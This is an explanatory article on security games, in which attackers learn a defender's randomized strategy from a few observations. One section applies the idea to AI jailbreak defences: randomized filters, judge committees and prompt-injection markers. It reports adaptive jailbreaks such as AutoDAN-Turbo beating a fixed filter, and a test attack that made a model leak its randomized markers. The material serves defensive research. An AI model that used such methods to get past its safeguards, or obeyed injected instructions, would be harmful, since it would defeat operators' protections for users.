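# Attackers who learn a defender's randomized strategy from limited observation

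## Randomized defences and what an attacker can learn about them

A randomized defence is a way to protect several things with too few guards. The defender sets a probability for each possible arrangement of the guards, then picks one at random each time according to those probabilities. Airport police place checkpoints this way, and since about 2024 researchers have proposed the same idea for the filters and instructions that surround AI chatbots. Nobody can tell in advance where the guards will be, but an attacker who watches for long enough can work out the probabilities. The value of the defence depends on how much that knowledge helps the attacker.

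### Security games

The standard model is the security game, a two-player game between a defender and an attacker. Its best-known application is at Los Angeles International Airport. Pita, Jain and colleagues explain in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that the police have too few officers to check cars at all hours on all the roads into the airport. If the checkpoints followed a fixed timetable, an attacker could watch the roads and plan around it. In August 2007 the police began using a program called ARMOR, which randomly chooses which roads to check. For example, it might choose roads 1 and 2 on Monday morning and roads 1 and 3 on Tuesday.

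A pure strategy, or configuration, is one specific placement of the guards. The defender commits to a mixed strategy, or mix, which gives each configuration a probability. A draw is the configuration in force on one occasion. The attacker watches for a while, then picks one target and attacks it once. An observation is whatever the attacker learns from one draw.

For the payoffs, only one feature of the mix matters: the coverage probability of each target, meaning the chance that a guard is there. To find it, add up the probabilities of all the configurations that include the target. A program that chose evenly between the two pairs of roads above would cover road 1 with probability 1, and roads 2 and 3 with probability 0.5 each. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, writes both players' expected payoffs entirely in terms of these numbers. Suppose the defender gets *R* when an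 attack on some target meets a guard and *P* (a smaller number, usually negative) when it doesn't. If the coverage probability is *c*, an attack there gives the defender

*c* × *R* + (1 − *c*) × *P*

on average. The attacker's expected payoff has the same form, with the attacker's own two numbers in place of *R* and *P*.

An attacker who knows the mix can do this sum for every target and choose the best. The defender can do the same sums and picks the mix with the highest expected payoff for the defender after the attacker responds. That payoff is called the Stackelberg value, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first. By convention, an attacker who is indifferent between targets chooses the one the defender prefers. This assumption is reasonable because the defender can usually make that target strictly the best for the attacker by changing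 the mix slightly.

In a zero-sum game, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Xu's example is a metro patrol against fare dodgers, where one side collects the fine that the other pays. General-sum games drop that restriction. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, hold that the games behind deployed systems are not zero-sum, because a terrorist may care about the propaganda value of a target or the expense of the attack, which may matter little to the police. Xu, however, counts some deployed systems as zero-sum, including the metro patrols.

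### Knowing the mix and knowing the draw

An attacker who has "learned" a random defence may know the mix, for example that road 2 has a checkpoint on half of all mornings, or the draw, for example that road 2 has no checkpoint this morning. People who use the word often don't say which they mean, though the consequences are very different.

The Stackelberg model assumes that the attacker knows the defender's mix. In a zero-sum game with a single attack, surveillance that reveals only the mix therefore cannot leave a defender who uses an optimal mix with less than the Stackelberg value in expectation. Whatever the attacker believes, they must choose some target, and under this mix no target offers a higher expected gain than the one a fully informed attacker would choose. Since the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, a fully informed attacker is the worst case for the defender.

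Take away the zero-sum condition and the argument fails, sometimes in an odd direction. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game in which a leader chooses *a* or *b* and a follower chooses *c* or *d*:

| | Follower plays *c* | Follower plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays *a* | leader 1, follower 1 | leader 3, follower 0 |
| Leader plays *b* | leader 0, follower 0 | leader 2, follower 1 |

A leader who commits to an even mix of *a* and *b* makes the follower indifferent between *c* and *d*. The follower then plays *d*, and the leader's expected payoff is 2.5. If the follower never hears of the commitment, it expects *a*, because *a* beats *b* for the leader whatever the follower does, and it replies with *c*. A leader who sticks to the even mix then gets only 0.5, so secrecy hurts this leader.

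Even in a zero-sum game, knowing the outcome of the draw helps an attacker, who can then go where the guard isn't. The airport models assume that attackers can't do this. In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, An, Kempe and colleagues argue from real cases and the advice of security experts that an attack is too complicated to launch as soon as someone has seen the day's checkpoints. In their example, the attackers watch for 20 days, plan, and strike a week later, after the checkpoints have moved at random many times. The assumption seems reasonable for a car bomb, but it needs a separate justification where an attack takes seconds.

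### A game with two targets

An and colleagues also give an example small enough to solve by hand. The defender has one guard for two targets, which are worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker. A failed attack is worth 0 to both sides, and the game is zero-sum, so the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains from a successful attack.

Suppose first that the guard never moves and the attacker knows where it stands. If the guard is at target 1, the attacker attacks target 2 and the defender gets −0.99. If the guard is at target 2, the defender gets −1. So the best the defender can get with a fixed guard is −0.99.

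Next, let the defender put the guard at target 1 with probability *x* and at target 2 otherwise, and let the attacker know *x*. An attack on target 1 succeeds when the guard is at target 2, so it is worth 1 − *x* on average. An attack on target 2 is worth 0.99*x*. The attacker takes the larger of the two. Raising *x* lowers the first and raises the second, so the defender does best where they meet:

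1 − *x* = 0.99*x*, which gives *x* = 1/1.99 ≈ 0.5025.

Either attack is then worth 0.99/1.99, or about 0.4975, and the Stackelberg value is about −0.4975.

Finally, an attacker who has seen nothing still has a prior, a belief about the mix before any observation. Under a uniform prior, every value of *x* is equally likely, so the attacker expects to find the guard at each target half the time. Target 1 then looks worth 0.5 and target 2 looks worth 0.495, so the attacker chooses target 1. A defender who knows this leaves the guard at target 1 permanently and gets a payoff of 0.

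| What the attacker knows | The defender's best choice | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fixed guard stands | Guard target 1 | −0.99 |
| The mix, but not the draw | Guard target 1 with probability 0.5025 | −0.4975 |
| Nothing (uniform prior) | Guard target 1 always | 0 |

The gain from randomizing is the Stackelberg value minus the payoff of the best fixed configuration when the attacker knows it. Here it is −0.4975 − (−0.99), or about 0.49. The gain from secrecy is the defender's payoff above the Stackelberg value when the attacker has seen only a few draws. At zero observations it is about 0.50, the maximum in this game. After a handful of observations, the defender's payoff is between −0.4975 and 0, though An and colleagues found that an extra observation does not always lower it.

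The two gains are similar in size, but only the gain from randomizing survives full knowledge of the mix. At *x* = 0.5025 both targets give the attacker the same payoff, so what the attacker has seen or believes makes no difference. The gain from secrecy depends on the attacker being wrong in a way the defender can foresee. Korzhyk and colleagues note that in zero-sum games the usual solution concepts all agree, whether the players move together or one after the other. An attacker who has observed nothing, but who works out what a sensible defender would do, can therefore hold the defender to −0.4975. The choice that earns the defender 0 is a fixed guard, and the defender loses 0.99 as soon as the attacker finds out about it.

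If the attacker always learns the draw, and so knows where the guard is, randomizing is slightly worse than always guarding target 1. The 0.5025 mix loses 0.99 about half the time and 1 the other half, an average loss of about 0.995, while a guard fixed at target 1 loses 0.99.

The gain from randomizing also depends heavily on the two targets having nearly equal values. If target 2 were worth 0.1 instead of 0.99, the defender would lose only 0.1 with a known fixed guard at target 1, and the best mix would reduce that loss to about 0.09. A defender has little reason to randomize when one target matters far more than the rest.

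### Jailbreaks and safeguard configurations

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce harmful content that its operator has tried to prevent. *SoK* (2026), a systematization of the field, sorts defences against jailbreaks into five types by the stage at which they act. One type screens the user's text before the model receives it. Operators can also vary the system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text), the settings that control how the model picks its next word, and the separate models that check the answer. A safeguard configuration is one specific combination of these.

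A few components can produce many configurations. In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) formed committees of three judge models from a pool of six, which gives 20 possible committees. They compared all 20 and did not pick among them at random, but an operator could, and adding a choice of five system prompts would give 100 configurations. In security-game terms, the jailbreak methods are the targets. If 12 of the 20 committees would catch a certain method and the operator picks each committee with equal probability, that method's coverage probability is 0.6.

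Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) point out in *FlexLLM* that attackers can query a fixed model until they know enough to break it, and that a prompt that works once tends to keep working. Their defence randomly picks the system prompt and word-choice settings for each run, using probabilities set beforehand. However, the attacker they assume prepares prompts on a different model and never queries the target, so their threat model leaves out the learning that motivates the defence. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes another version, which picks at random among several language models for each query. Security researchers call such schemes moving target defences.

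There is good evidence that attackers who adapt get past a fixed defence, which is the first half of the argument. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tested the filter Llama Guard 3 in front of DeepSeek V4 Flash, the easiest to break of their three models. The filter cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 26% to under 3%. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that revises its prompts based on the replies, it cut the rate only from 98% to 97.9%. Their remedy was a defence that learns from its failures, and the result does not show whether a random choice among filters would have done better than the one filter.

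*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found moving target defence to be the least explored of ten strategies for protecting AI agents, at 5.4% of the sources it labelled, and warned that it can make agents unstable and much less reliable. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) treats the operator as the leader and the jailbreaker as the one who responds, but leaves games with an element of chance to future work.

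The difference between mix and draw also matters in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model has to process. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) attributes the problem to the predictable layout of prompts, and proposes enclosing the user's text between a pair of markers drawn at random for each request. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) note that the pool of 84 marker pairs is public, so the attacker knows the mix. They worry that a pair leaked in one reply stays usable later, though it works only when the same pair is drawn again, which under an even draw happens once in 84 requests on average. They replace the pool with a new pair generated for each request. One of their test attacks told the model to repeat its markers, and the markers leaked every time under both schemes. With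 freshly generated markers the leak does little harm, because the pair is no longer in use by the time the attacker reads it.

### What the operator has to decide

An operator can partly control what the attacker sees. In the model of An and colleagues, one drive around the airport entrances reveals the whole configuration. A jailbreaker typically sees only an answer or a refusal and has to guess which filter was responsible, unless the refusal reveals it.

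The operator also partly controls how long an attacker can watch the same mix or configuration, by choosing how often to change the mix and whether to draw a new configuration for each query, session, account or period (the redraw unit). If a draw lasts for a whole session, a jailbreaker has time to find out which configuration is in force and then use that knowledge, which the week's delay at the airport prevents.

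Someone who loiters near checkpoints to watch them risks arrest and loses time. An and colleagues model this by deducting a fixed amount from the attacker's payoff for each observation. Querying a chatbot takes little time or money and carries little risk, unless the operator limits queries or closes accounts.

The number of tries may matter most. The airport attacker strikes once, and the Stackelberg value is the payoff from that one strike. For a jailbreaker, each probe is itself an attempt, and they may be able to try again after a refusal. At the 0.4975 chance of success in the two-target game, three independent tries would succeed at least once about 87% of the time.

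## Deciding what one observation reveals

A defender who plans for an attacker with limited knowledge has to assume what the attacker sees each time the defender randomly picks an action, and how the attacker turns that into a belief about the randomized strategy. Researchers have made these assumptions in at least six ways. A strategy that is best under one set of assumptions can do badly under another, so the defender has to choose the assumptions before calculating a strategy.

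### Seeing whole configurations

An and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the whole configuration each time, like someone who drives past every entrance to the airport. Each configuration is drawn independently from a mix that stays the same while the attacker watches. The attacker starts with a prior over possible mixes and updates it by Bayes' rule, which shifts belief towards the mixes that make the observed configurations likely.

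Their prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities that add up to 1. It has one parameter, α (alpha), for each configuration. To find how much weight the prior gives to a particular mix, raise each configuration's probability to the power of its alpha and multiply the results together. If every alpha is 0, all mixes are equally likely. Each time the attacker sees a configuration, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of every mix by the probability which that mix gives to the configuration. This just adds 1 to the exponent. After some number of observations, the attacker's average estimate of the probability of configuration A is

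(*α* + *o* + 1) / (sum of all the alphas + number of configurations + number of observations),

where *α* is the parameter for A and *o* is the number of times A has turned up. (Most textbooks use a parameter that is larger by 1, and their formula has no "+ 1" at the top.)

Suppose there are two configurations, A and B, both alphas are 0, and the attacker has seen A in three of four draws. The formula gives the probability of A as (0 + 3 + 1) / (0 + 2 + 4) = 4/6, or about 0.67. A simpler attacker would use the raw frequency, 3/4. The Bayesian attacker's estimate is closer to one half because the formula adds one imaginary earlier observation of each configuration.

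The small difference between the Bayesian estimate and the raw frequency can change which target the attacker chooses. Suppose one guard can protect either of two targets, which are worth 1 and 0.4 to the attacker. A failed attack is worth 0, and A puts the guard at target 1. After seeing A in three of four draws, the Bayesian attacker estimates its probability at 4/6, values target 1 at about 0.33 and target 2 at 0.4 × 4/6, or about 0.27, and attacks target 1. The attacker who uses the raw frequency of 3/4 values them at 0.25 and 0.30, and attacks target 2.

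The defender can lose by misjudging how the attacker interprets observations. Suppose the same game is zero-sum and the attacker makes four observations. Against the Bayesian attacker, the defender does best by guarding target 1 with probability about 0.825. This gives an expected payoff of about −0.247, which beats the Stackelberg value of about −0.286. But against the attacker who uses raw frequencies, the same mix gets only about −0.308, because that attacker switches to target 2 after seeing the guard at target 1 three times, while the Bayesian attacker switches only after seeing it there all four times.

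The strength of the prior also matters. In most of their experiments, An and colleagues used five targets, one guard and an alpha of 10 for every configuration. In the formula, this has the same effect as 55 imaginary draws spread evenly over the five targets. An attacker who then saw the guard at the same target ten times in a row would still estimate only a 21/65 chance, or about 32%, of finding it there. When An and colleagues varied the strength of the prior, the defender's payoff was higher against attackers with stronger priors, who learn more slowly. They also tried an attacker who starts from a better-informed prior, found by solving the game as if it were zero-sum. That prior seems reasonable for an attacker who knows their own payoffs but not the defender's.

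The attacker estimates a target's coverage probability by adding up the believed probabilities of all the configurations that include it. Suppose again that 12 of the 20 possible committees of judge models catch a certain jailbreak method. With every alpha at 0, an attacker who has seen nothing expects a coverage probability of 12/20. If they see ten draws, and only two of those committees catch the method, the estimate falls to (12 + 2) / (20 + 10), or about 0.47, compared with a raw frequency of 0.2. The attacker only needs to count how many of the ten committees would have caught the method, not recognize which committees they were. A chatbot reveals roughly that much when it answers or blocks a query.

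### Seeing part of the defence

Watching every target may be too expensive or too risky for an attacker. *Security Games with Partial Surveillance* (Zhang and Luo, 2014) models an attacker who first decides which targets to watch, weighing each target's attractiveness against the cost of watching it. The attacker then learns the exact coverage probability of each watched target, but only the total coverage probability of the rest.

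Suppose one guard protects four targets and the attacker watches two of them, finding coverage probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. The other two must share the remaining 0.3, so either could have any coverage from 0 to 0.3. If one of these is worth 10 to the attacker when unguarded and 0 otherwise, attacking it has an expected value between 7 and 10. The attacker in the model reduces this range to a single number, using a rule that accounts for how ambiguous the information is, and then compares that number with the expected values of attacking the watched targets.

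The model suits an attacker who can study a couple of buildings closely but would attract attention by touring the whole site. Zhang and Luo report that the attacker does better when watching more targets, and that the defender's payoff moves towards the Stackelberg value. They give no figures, so their paper supports the direction of the effect but not its size. It is also a strong assumption that the attacker has exact knowledge of the watched targets, since getting it would take many visits.

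Outsiders cannot see some security measures, however long they watch. Police can show how often they put a uniformed officer at a gate, but an outsider cannot check how often they send one in plain clothes. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, handles this by grouping together the defender's actions that outsiders cannot tell apart. Over time, the defender can build a reputation for how often it acts from each group, but not for which actions it chooses within a group.

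Conitzer's example has four actions for the defender and two replies for the attacker, here called *X* and *Y*:

| | Attacker plays *X* | Attacker plays *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays *a* | defender 7, attacker 0 | defender 2, attacker 1 |
| Defender plays *b* | defender 6, attacker 1 | defender 0, attacker 0 |
| Defender plays *c* | defender 5, attacker 0 | defender 0, attacker 1 |
| Defender plays *d* | defender 4, attacker 1 | defender 1, attacker 0 |

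If the attacker can tell all four actions apart, the defender commits to an even mix of *a* and *b*. The attacker is then indifferent between *X* and *Y* and plays *X* by the usual convention, so the defender gets 6.5. If the attacker sees nothing, they expect *a*, the defender's best action against either reply, so they play *Y* and the defender gets 2.

Now suppose that *a* looks the same as *b*, and *c* looks the same as *d*. The attacker can no longer believe a promise to play *b* half the time, because the defender could earn more by playing *a* instead, without being caught. The defender's best remaining plan is to play *a* and *d* half the time each. The attacker responds by playing *X* and *Y* equally often, which gives the defender 3.5 on average. If the attacker played *X* more often, the defender would secretly switch from *d* to *c*, so the plan would no longer be believable.

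This model becomes the Stackelberg model if all the actions look different. If they all look the same, its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Conitzer also proves that solutions for the cases in between are hard to compute, even when no group has more than two actions.

In a zero-sum game, hiding measures doesn't change the defender's best expected payoff, because the solution is the same with or without commitment. Hidden measures become a problem when the defender has a private reason to cut corners. For example, an AI operator may announce that a slow, expensive check runs on one query in ten. If no user can tell whether the check ran, the operator can save money by skipping it, and a sensible attacker will take that into account.

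### When the defender is unsure what the attacker knows

An attacker may also learn the whole mix at once, for instance from an insider or a leaked settings file. In *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011) assume that the attacker sees the exact mix with some probability and otherwise sees nothing. The defender has to choose a mix without knowing which will happen.

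The solution can be strange. In one of their games, the defender chooses between *U* and *D* and the attacker has four replies:

| | Defender plays *U* | Defender plays *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker plays reply 1 | defender 9, attacker 10 | defender 10, attacker 0 |
| Attacker plays reply 2 | defender 0, attacker 9 | defender 1, attacker 8 |
| Attacker plays reply 3 | defender 1, attacker 8 | defender 0, attacker 9 |
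| Attacker plays reply 4 | defender 10, attacker 0 | defender 9, attacker 10 |

An attacker who sees the defender's mix of *U* and *D* will choose reply 1 if the defender plays *U* at least 8/9 of the time. At exactly 8/9, the defender gets about 9.11. Playing *D* 8/9 of the time gives the defender the same payoff, but the attacker chooses reply 4. If the attacker sees nothing, then in the only equilibrium the defender plays *U* and *D* equally often and gets 0.5.

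Suppose that the attacker sees the mix 99% of the time and sees nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, the defender tosses a coin to choose between the mix that mostly plays *U* and the mix that mostly plays *D*, then draws an action from the chosen mix. If the defender always chose the mostly-*U* mix, an attacker who saw nothing would guess this and choose reply 1. The defender earns more from *D* against reply 1, so it would do better to switch to the mostly-*D* mix, which is just as good when the attacker sees the mix. Similar reasoning rules out always choosing the mostly-*D* mix. In tests on random games with 15 actions per player, the defender very rarely needed to randomize over mixes.

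They point out the practical drawback that somebody has to supply the probability that the attacker can see the mix. Often this number hardly matters. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of security games the Stackelberg mix is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. This holds when a guard who can cover several targets together can also cover any smaller selection of them, as is true of the airport checkpoints. A defender in such a game can use the Stackelberg mix without knowing whether a rational attacker has seen it. The result also assumes that the attacker chooses one target. When Korzhyk and colleagues let the attacker hit several at once, the Stackelberg mix failed to be an equilibrium strategy in a relatively large number of their test games.

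The attacker may also have a roughly correct picture of the mix, but with errors that the defender can't predict. In *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty*, Yin, Jain and colleagues assume only that the attacker's estimate of each coverage probability lies within a fixed distance of the truth. Their program, RECON, looks for the mix that does best when the errors are as harmful to the defender as possible. It also allows for errors in the defender's execution, such as a dog team being called away mid-patrol.

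A game with one guard and two targets shows how a small error in the attacker's estimate can hurt the defender. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 10 if the guard is there and 0 if not. An attack on target 2 gives the defender 0 if the guard is there and −10 if not. At either target the attacker gets −1 if the guard is there and 1 if not, so they attack the target they think is less likely to be guarded. The Stackelberg mix covers each target half the time, and the attacker breaks the tie by choosing target 1, which gives the defender 5 on average. If the attacker even slightly underestimates the coverage of target 2, they attack it instead and the defender gets −5 on average. If the estimates can be off by up to 0.1, the defender can ensure that the attacker still chooses target 1 by covering it with probability just under 0.4 and target 2 with probability just over 0.6. This guarantees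 the defender an average payoff of about 4, which is about 1 less than the Stackelberg mix gives when the attacker's estimates are correct.

Yin and colleagues tested RECON on random games with up to 80 targets and enough guards to cover a fifth of them. With 80 targets and errors of up to 0.1 on both sides, RECON's average worst-case payoff was −0.7, compared with −8.0 for the standard Stackelberg mix and −8.4 for COBRA, a method that Pita and Tambe (2010) designed for human attackers. RECON was bound to win this comparison because it maximizes the worst-case payoff. The standard mix's sensitivity to small errors is more informative. With 80 targets, errors of only 0.01 lowered its payoff from 2.9 to a worst case of −7.0.

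An and colleagues object that RECON does not explain where the errors come from, so the user has to set a limit on their size by hand. Sampling error gives some idea of a realistic limit. If a road has a checkpoint on half of all mornings, an attacker who counts for 20 mornings will estimate that rate to within 0.1 only about 74% of the time, so a limit of 0.1 would be too small about one time in four.

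Observation errors matter here because the game is not zero-sum. The attacker is indifferent between the two targets, while the defender cares a great deal which one the attacker chooses. In a zero-sum game with a single attack, only the defender's own mistakes could make an optimal mix yield less than the Stackelberg value.

### When part of the current draw leaks

All the models so far concern what the attacker knows about the mix. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) models an attacker who knows the mix and also learns, just before attacking, whether a guard is at one particular target. This leak is more serious for the defender, because the Stackelberg value already allows for an attacker who knows the mix but is not guaranteed against one who also knows part of the assignment drawn from it.

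Their example is a zero-sum game with four targets and two guards. If the attacker chooses target 1 or 2, the defender gets 1 if the target is guarded and −2 if it is unguarded. For target 3 or 4, the defender gets 2 if it is guarded and −1 if it is unguarded. Without a leak, the defender should cover targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each. The defender then gets 0 on average, whichever target the attacker chooses.

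Suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 is guarded. The simplest way to get the right coverage is to guard targets 1 and 2 together two thirds of the time, and targets 3 and 4 together otherwise. But seeing target 1 then reveals the whole configuration. If it is guarded, the attacker attacks target 3 or 4 and the defender gets −1. If not, the attacker attacks target 1 and the defender gets −2. The defender's average payoff is −4/3.

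The defender can get the same coverage by spreading the probability over all six pairs of targets, so that a look at target 1 says less about the others. It can do better still by giving up that coverage and always keeping a guard at target 1, which makes the leak worthless:

| Mix | Defender's payoff with the leak |
|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3, targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 | −4/3 |
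| The same coverage, spread over all six pairs | −8/9 |
| Target 1 always, plus target 2 with probability 5/9, or target 3 or 4 with probability 2/9 each | −1/3 |

Xu and colleagues prove that the last mix is the best possible for this leak. The first two mixes have identical coverage probabilities but very different results. So when the draw can leak, the defender has to consider which targets tend to have guards at the same time, as well as each target's coverage probability.

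A leak makes the defender's best mix much harder to find. Without one, the defender can solve a small problem with one unknown per target. Xu and colleagues show that, with a leak, a key step in the calculation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A fast method for this step would also find the most closely connected group of a given size in any network, a problem already known to be NP-hard. The calculation is manageable if only a few targets can leak, though the time roughly doubles with each extra one.

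The standard method for turning coverage probabilities into configurations takes the targets in a fixed order and never uses more than *n* + 1 configurations for *n* targets. With so few configurations, an attacker who observes one target can infer a lot about the others. Xu and colleagues use a good shortcut. They shuffle the order before each draw, which keeps the coverage probabilities the same but produces far more configurations.

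In simulations with 20 targets and 10 guards, a leak did about half as much damage under the optimal mix as under the standard method. With payoffs from Los Angeles airport, it did about 65% as much. The optimal mix took around three minutes per simulated game to compute, while the other methods took seconds. Shuffling came close to the optimum when any target could leak. Leaks did more damage when the attacker chose which target leaked than when it was random. When only five targets could leak, the optimal mix lost very little. Better randomizing can therefore reduce the damage, but much of it remains when any target can leak. The defender may gain more by stopping the leak, for example by removing the name of the filter from a chatbot's refusals.

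### Which model to use

The most important question is whether the attacker can see any part of the draw and act before it changes. If they can, the defender needs a leakage model, even if the attacker has made only one observation. For an AI safeguard, whether the attacker can do this depends mainly on the redraw unit.

If the draw is safe, the next thing to ask is whether the game is zero-sum. If it is, and the attacker strikes only once, the optimal Stackelberg mix guarantees its value whatever the attacker believes. A more detailed model is then useful only for earning something extra from secrecy. In other games the attacker's blind spots and mistakes can hurt the defender, and the right model depends on where the attacker's information comes from:

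| What the attacker has to go on | Model | An example of what a wrong assumption costs |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of whole configurations | Dirichlet update or raw frequency | In the game with targets worth 1 and 0.4, planning for the wrong one gives −0.308, below the Stackelberg value of −0.286 |
| A few watched targets | Partial surveillance | The attacker may have watched a target that the defender left weak because it seemed unlikely to attract attention |
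| Visible measures only | Partial commitment | In Conitzer's game, a defender who relies on a promise that nobody can check expects 6.5 and gets 1 |
| Possibly a copy of the mix | All-or-nothing observability | In the game with four replies, a defender who wrongly assumes that the mix is secret gets 0.5 instead of 9.11 |
| A rough impression of the coverage | RECON | In the game with two targets, a tiny error turns 5 into −5 |

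A defender who is unsure may prefer to assume that the attacker knows the mix exactly, but this can also lower the defender's payoff. In one test by An and colleagues, with payoffs between −100 and 100, the attacker made five observations, and the defender got 35.9 less by planning for full knowledge than by planning for five observations. This attacker probably had the strong prior described above, the usual setting in their experiments, and would have learned very little from five observations. If the attacker learned faster, the defender would gain less by planning for limited observation.

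## Choosing the defence when the attacker has a fixed number of observations

An and colleagues find the defender's best randomized strategy against an attacker who sees whole configurations, updates a Dirichlet prior, and attacks after a known number of observations. Their method can gain the defender a lot, but a wrong guess about the number of observations can lose the defender even more.

### The defender's calculation

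The defender moves first and chooses a mix, knowing the attacker's prior and how many draws the attacker will watch. The attacker watches that many draws, updates the prior, and attacks the target that now looks best. The defender can't switch to a different mix on the days when someone is watching, because it doesn't know which days those are.

The attacker's choice of target depends only on the prior and on how often each configuration turned up, not on the order of the observations. So the defender can work out in advance which target the attacker will choose after each possible set of counts. The mix affects this choice only indirectly, by changing how likely each set of counts is. It also affects how likely the attacker is to meet a guard at the chosen target.

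The calculation has four steps:

1. List every possible set of counts.
2. For each set, find the attacker's estimate of every target's coverage and the target with the highest expected payoff. If targets tie, take the one the defender prefers.
3. For any given mix, multiply the probability of each set of counts by the defender's expected payoff at the target found in step 2, and add up the results.
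4. Search for the mix with the highest total.

The probability in step 3 is the number of orders in which the counts could arise, times each configuration's probability raised to the power of its count. For example, if configuration A has probability *a* and B has probability *b*, an attacker who makes three observations sees A twice and B once with probability 3*a*²*b*.

Step 4 is the hard one because the problem is nonconvex. The total is a polynomial that can have several peaks, so a program that climbs from one starting mix may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. An and colleagues ran a commercial solver from one, five and ten starting points, and the defender's payoff hardly changed, so they used a single start afterwards. This is reassuring but doesn't prove that the solver found the best mix.

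The list in step 1 also grows quickly with the number of configurations. With ten observations, five configurations give 1,001 sets of counts, and the 20 possible committees of judge models described earlier would give about 20 million. An operator could shorten the list by grouping committees that catch exactly the same jailbreak methods, since the attacker's estimates depend only on the total count for each group.

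### One to four observations in the two-target game

The game with one guard and two targets, worth 1 and 0.99, is small enough to solve by hand. As before, *x* is the probability that the guard is at target 1, and the attacker's prior over *x* is uniform.

Suppose the attacker makes one observation. If the guard is at target 1, the attacker estimates a 2/3 chance of finding it there again and attacks target 2. If the guard is at target 2, the attacker attacks target 1. The first case has probability *x* and costs the defender 0.99*x* on average. The second has probability 1 − *x* and costs 1 − *x*. The defender's expected payoff is therefore

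−0.99*x*² − (1 − *x*)².

The best *x* is 1/1.99, or about 0.5025, and the payoff is about −0.4975, both the same as against an attacker who knows the mix exactly. With no observations, the defender could leave the guard at target 1 and get 0. One observation removes the whole gain from secrecy, because the attacker now always avoids the target where the guard was. If the defender favours target 1, the attacker is more likely to see the guard there and go to target 2.

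With two observations, the attacker may see the guard once at each target. The attacker then thinks that both targets are equally likely to be guarded and chooses target 1, which is worth slightly more. Only an attacker who sees the guard at target 1 both times goes to target 2. The defender's payoff becomes

−(1 − *x*)(1 − *x*²) − 0.99*x*³.

The best *x* is now about 0.61. The payoff is about −0.4696, which An and colleagues print as −0.469. The second observation has made the attacker slightly worse off. The same method gives the payoffs for three and four observations:

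| Observations | The attacker chooses target 2 after seeing the guard at target 1 | Best *x* | Defender's payoff | Gain from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (never chooses it) | 1 | 0 | 0.498 |
| 1 | once | 0.502 | −0.4975 | 0 |
| 2 | twice | 0.610 | −0.4696 | 0.028 |
| 3 | at least twice | 0.502 | −0.4975 | less than 0.001 |
| 4 | at least three times | 0.560 | −0.4866 | 0.011 |

The payoff rises and falls with the number of observations because the attacker can form only a few different beliefs from a few observations. After one observation, the attacker's estimate for target 1 can only be 1/3 or 2/3. After two, it can be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. Only an even number of observations can produce an estimate of 1/2. At that estimate the attacker always chooses target 1, so the defender benefits from guarding target 1 more. An estimate of 1/2 is less likely after four observations than after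 two, so the defender gains less from it.

A stronger prior would not protect the defender here. If both alphas were 10, the attacker's choice for each set of counts in the table would stay the same, because the two targets are so close in value that a small imbalance in the counts determines which one the attacker chooses.

The defender benefits from secrecy for slightly longer when the targets' values differ more. In the game from the previous section with targets worth 1 and 0.4, an attacker who has seen the guard once at target 1 still attacks target 1. The defender can leave the guard there and get 0, so one observation doesn't lower its payoff. A second observation lowers the payoff to about −0.276, close to the Stackelberg value of −0.286. The payoff then rises slightly, to −0.261 with three observations and −0.247 with four.

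An and colleagues warn that a mix tuned to an exact number of observations could backfire badly if the number is slightly wrong. In the two-target game, for example, a defender who plans for two observations sets *x* to 0.61. The defender then gets about −0.520 if the attacker makes only one observation and about −0.532 if the attacker makes three. Both are worse than the −0.4975 that the Stackelberg mix guarantees. The defender therefore risks losing 0.023 or 0.034 to gain 0.028.

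### A faster approximation

To avoid the problem of several peaks, An and colleagues also tried a simplified calculation. In step 3, each set of counts contributes a probability multiplied by a payoff. The simplified version adds up the logarithms of these products instead. It first adds the same large number to every payoff, because negative numbers have no logarithm. The new problem is convex, so it has no false peaks and a solver can handle it quickly.

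The simplified version's answer can be quite different from the best mix. The original total gives more weight to likely sets of counts, while the simplified version weights the logarithm of each payoff equally. The simplified version also includes the logarithms of the probabilities, added over all sets of counts. This sum is highest when the defender uses every configuration equally often, so it pulls the answer towards an even mix.

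If the defender adds 2 to every payoff in the two-target game with two observations, the simplified version sets *x* to about 0.527 instead of 0.61, and the defender gets −0.487 instead of −0.470. If the defender adds 100, the logarithms of the payoffs hardly vary and *x* is almost exactly one half. The defender then gets −0.499, slightly below the Stackelberg value, and would have done better to ignore the observations.

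Tests on random games support this. In an initial report on the same model, An and colleagues compared the two versions over 250 trials with one guard. The simplified version was faster, by a margin that grew with the size of the game, but it gave the defender a lower payoff at every size. They found the same in later tests with a different range of payoffs. The simplified version might provide a starting mix for the full calculation, but a defender shouldn't use its answer directly.

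### Leaving some targets unguarded

Learning more does not always lead an attacker to consider more targets and so force the defender to guard more of them. An and colleagues show this with a zero-sum game that has one guard and three targets, two worth 1.3 and one worth 1. Alpha is 0 for every configuration.

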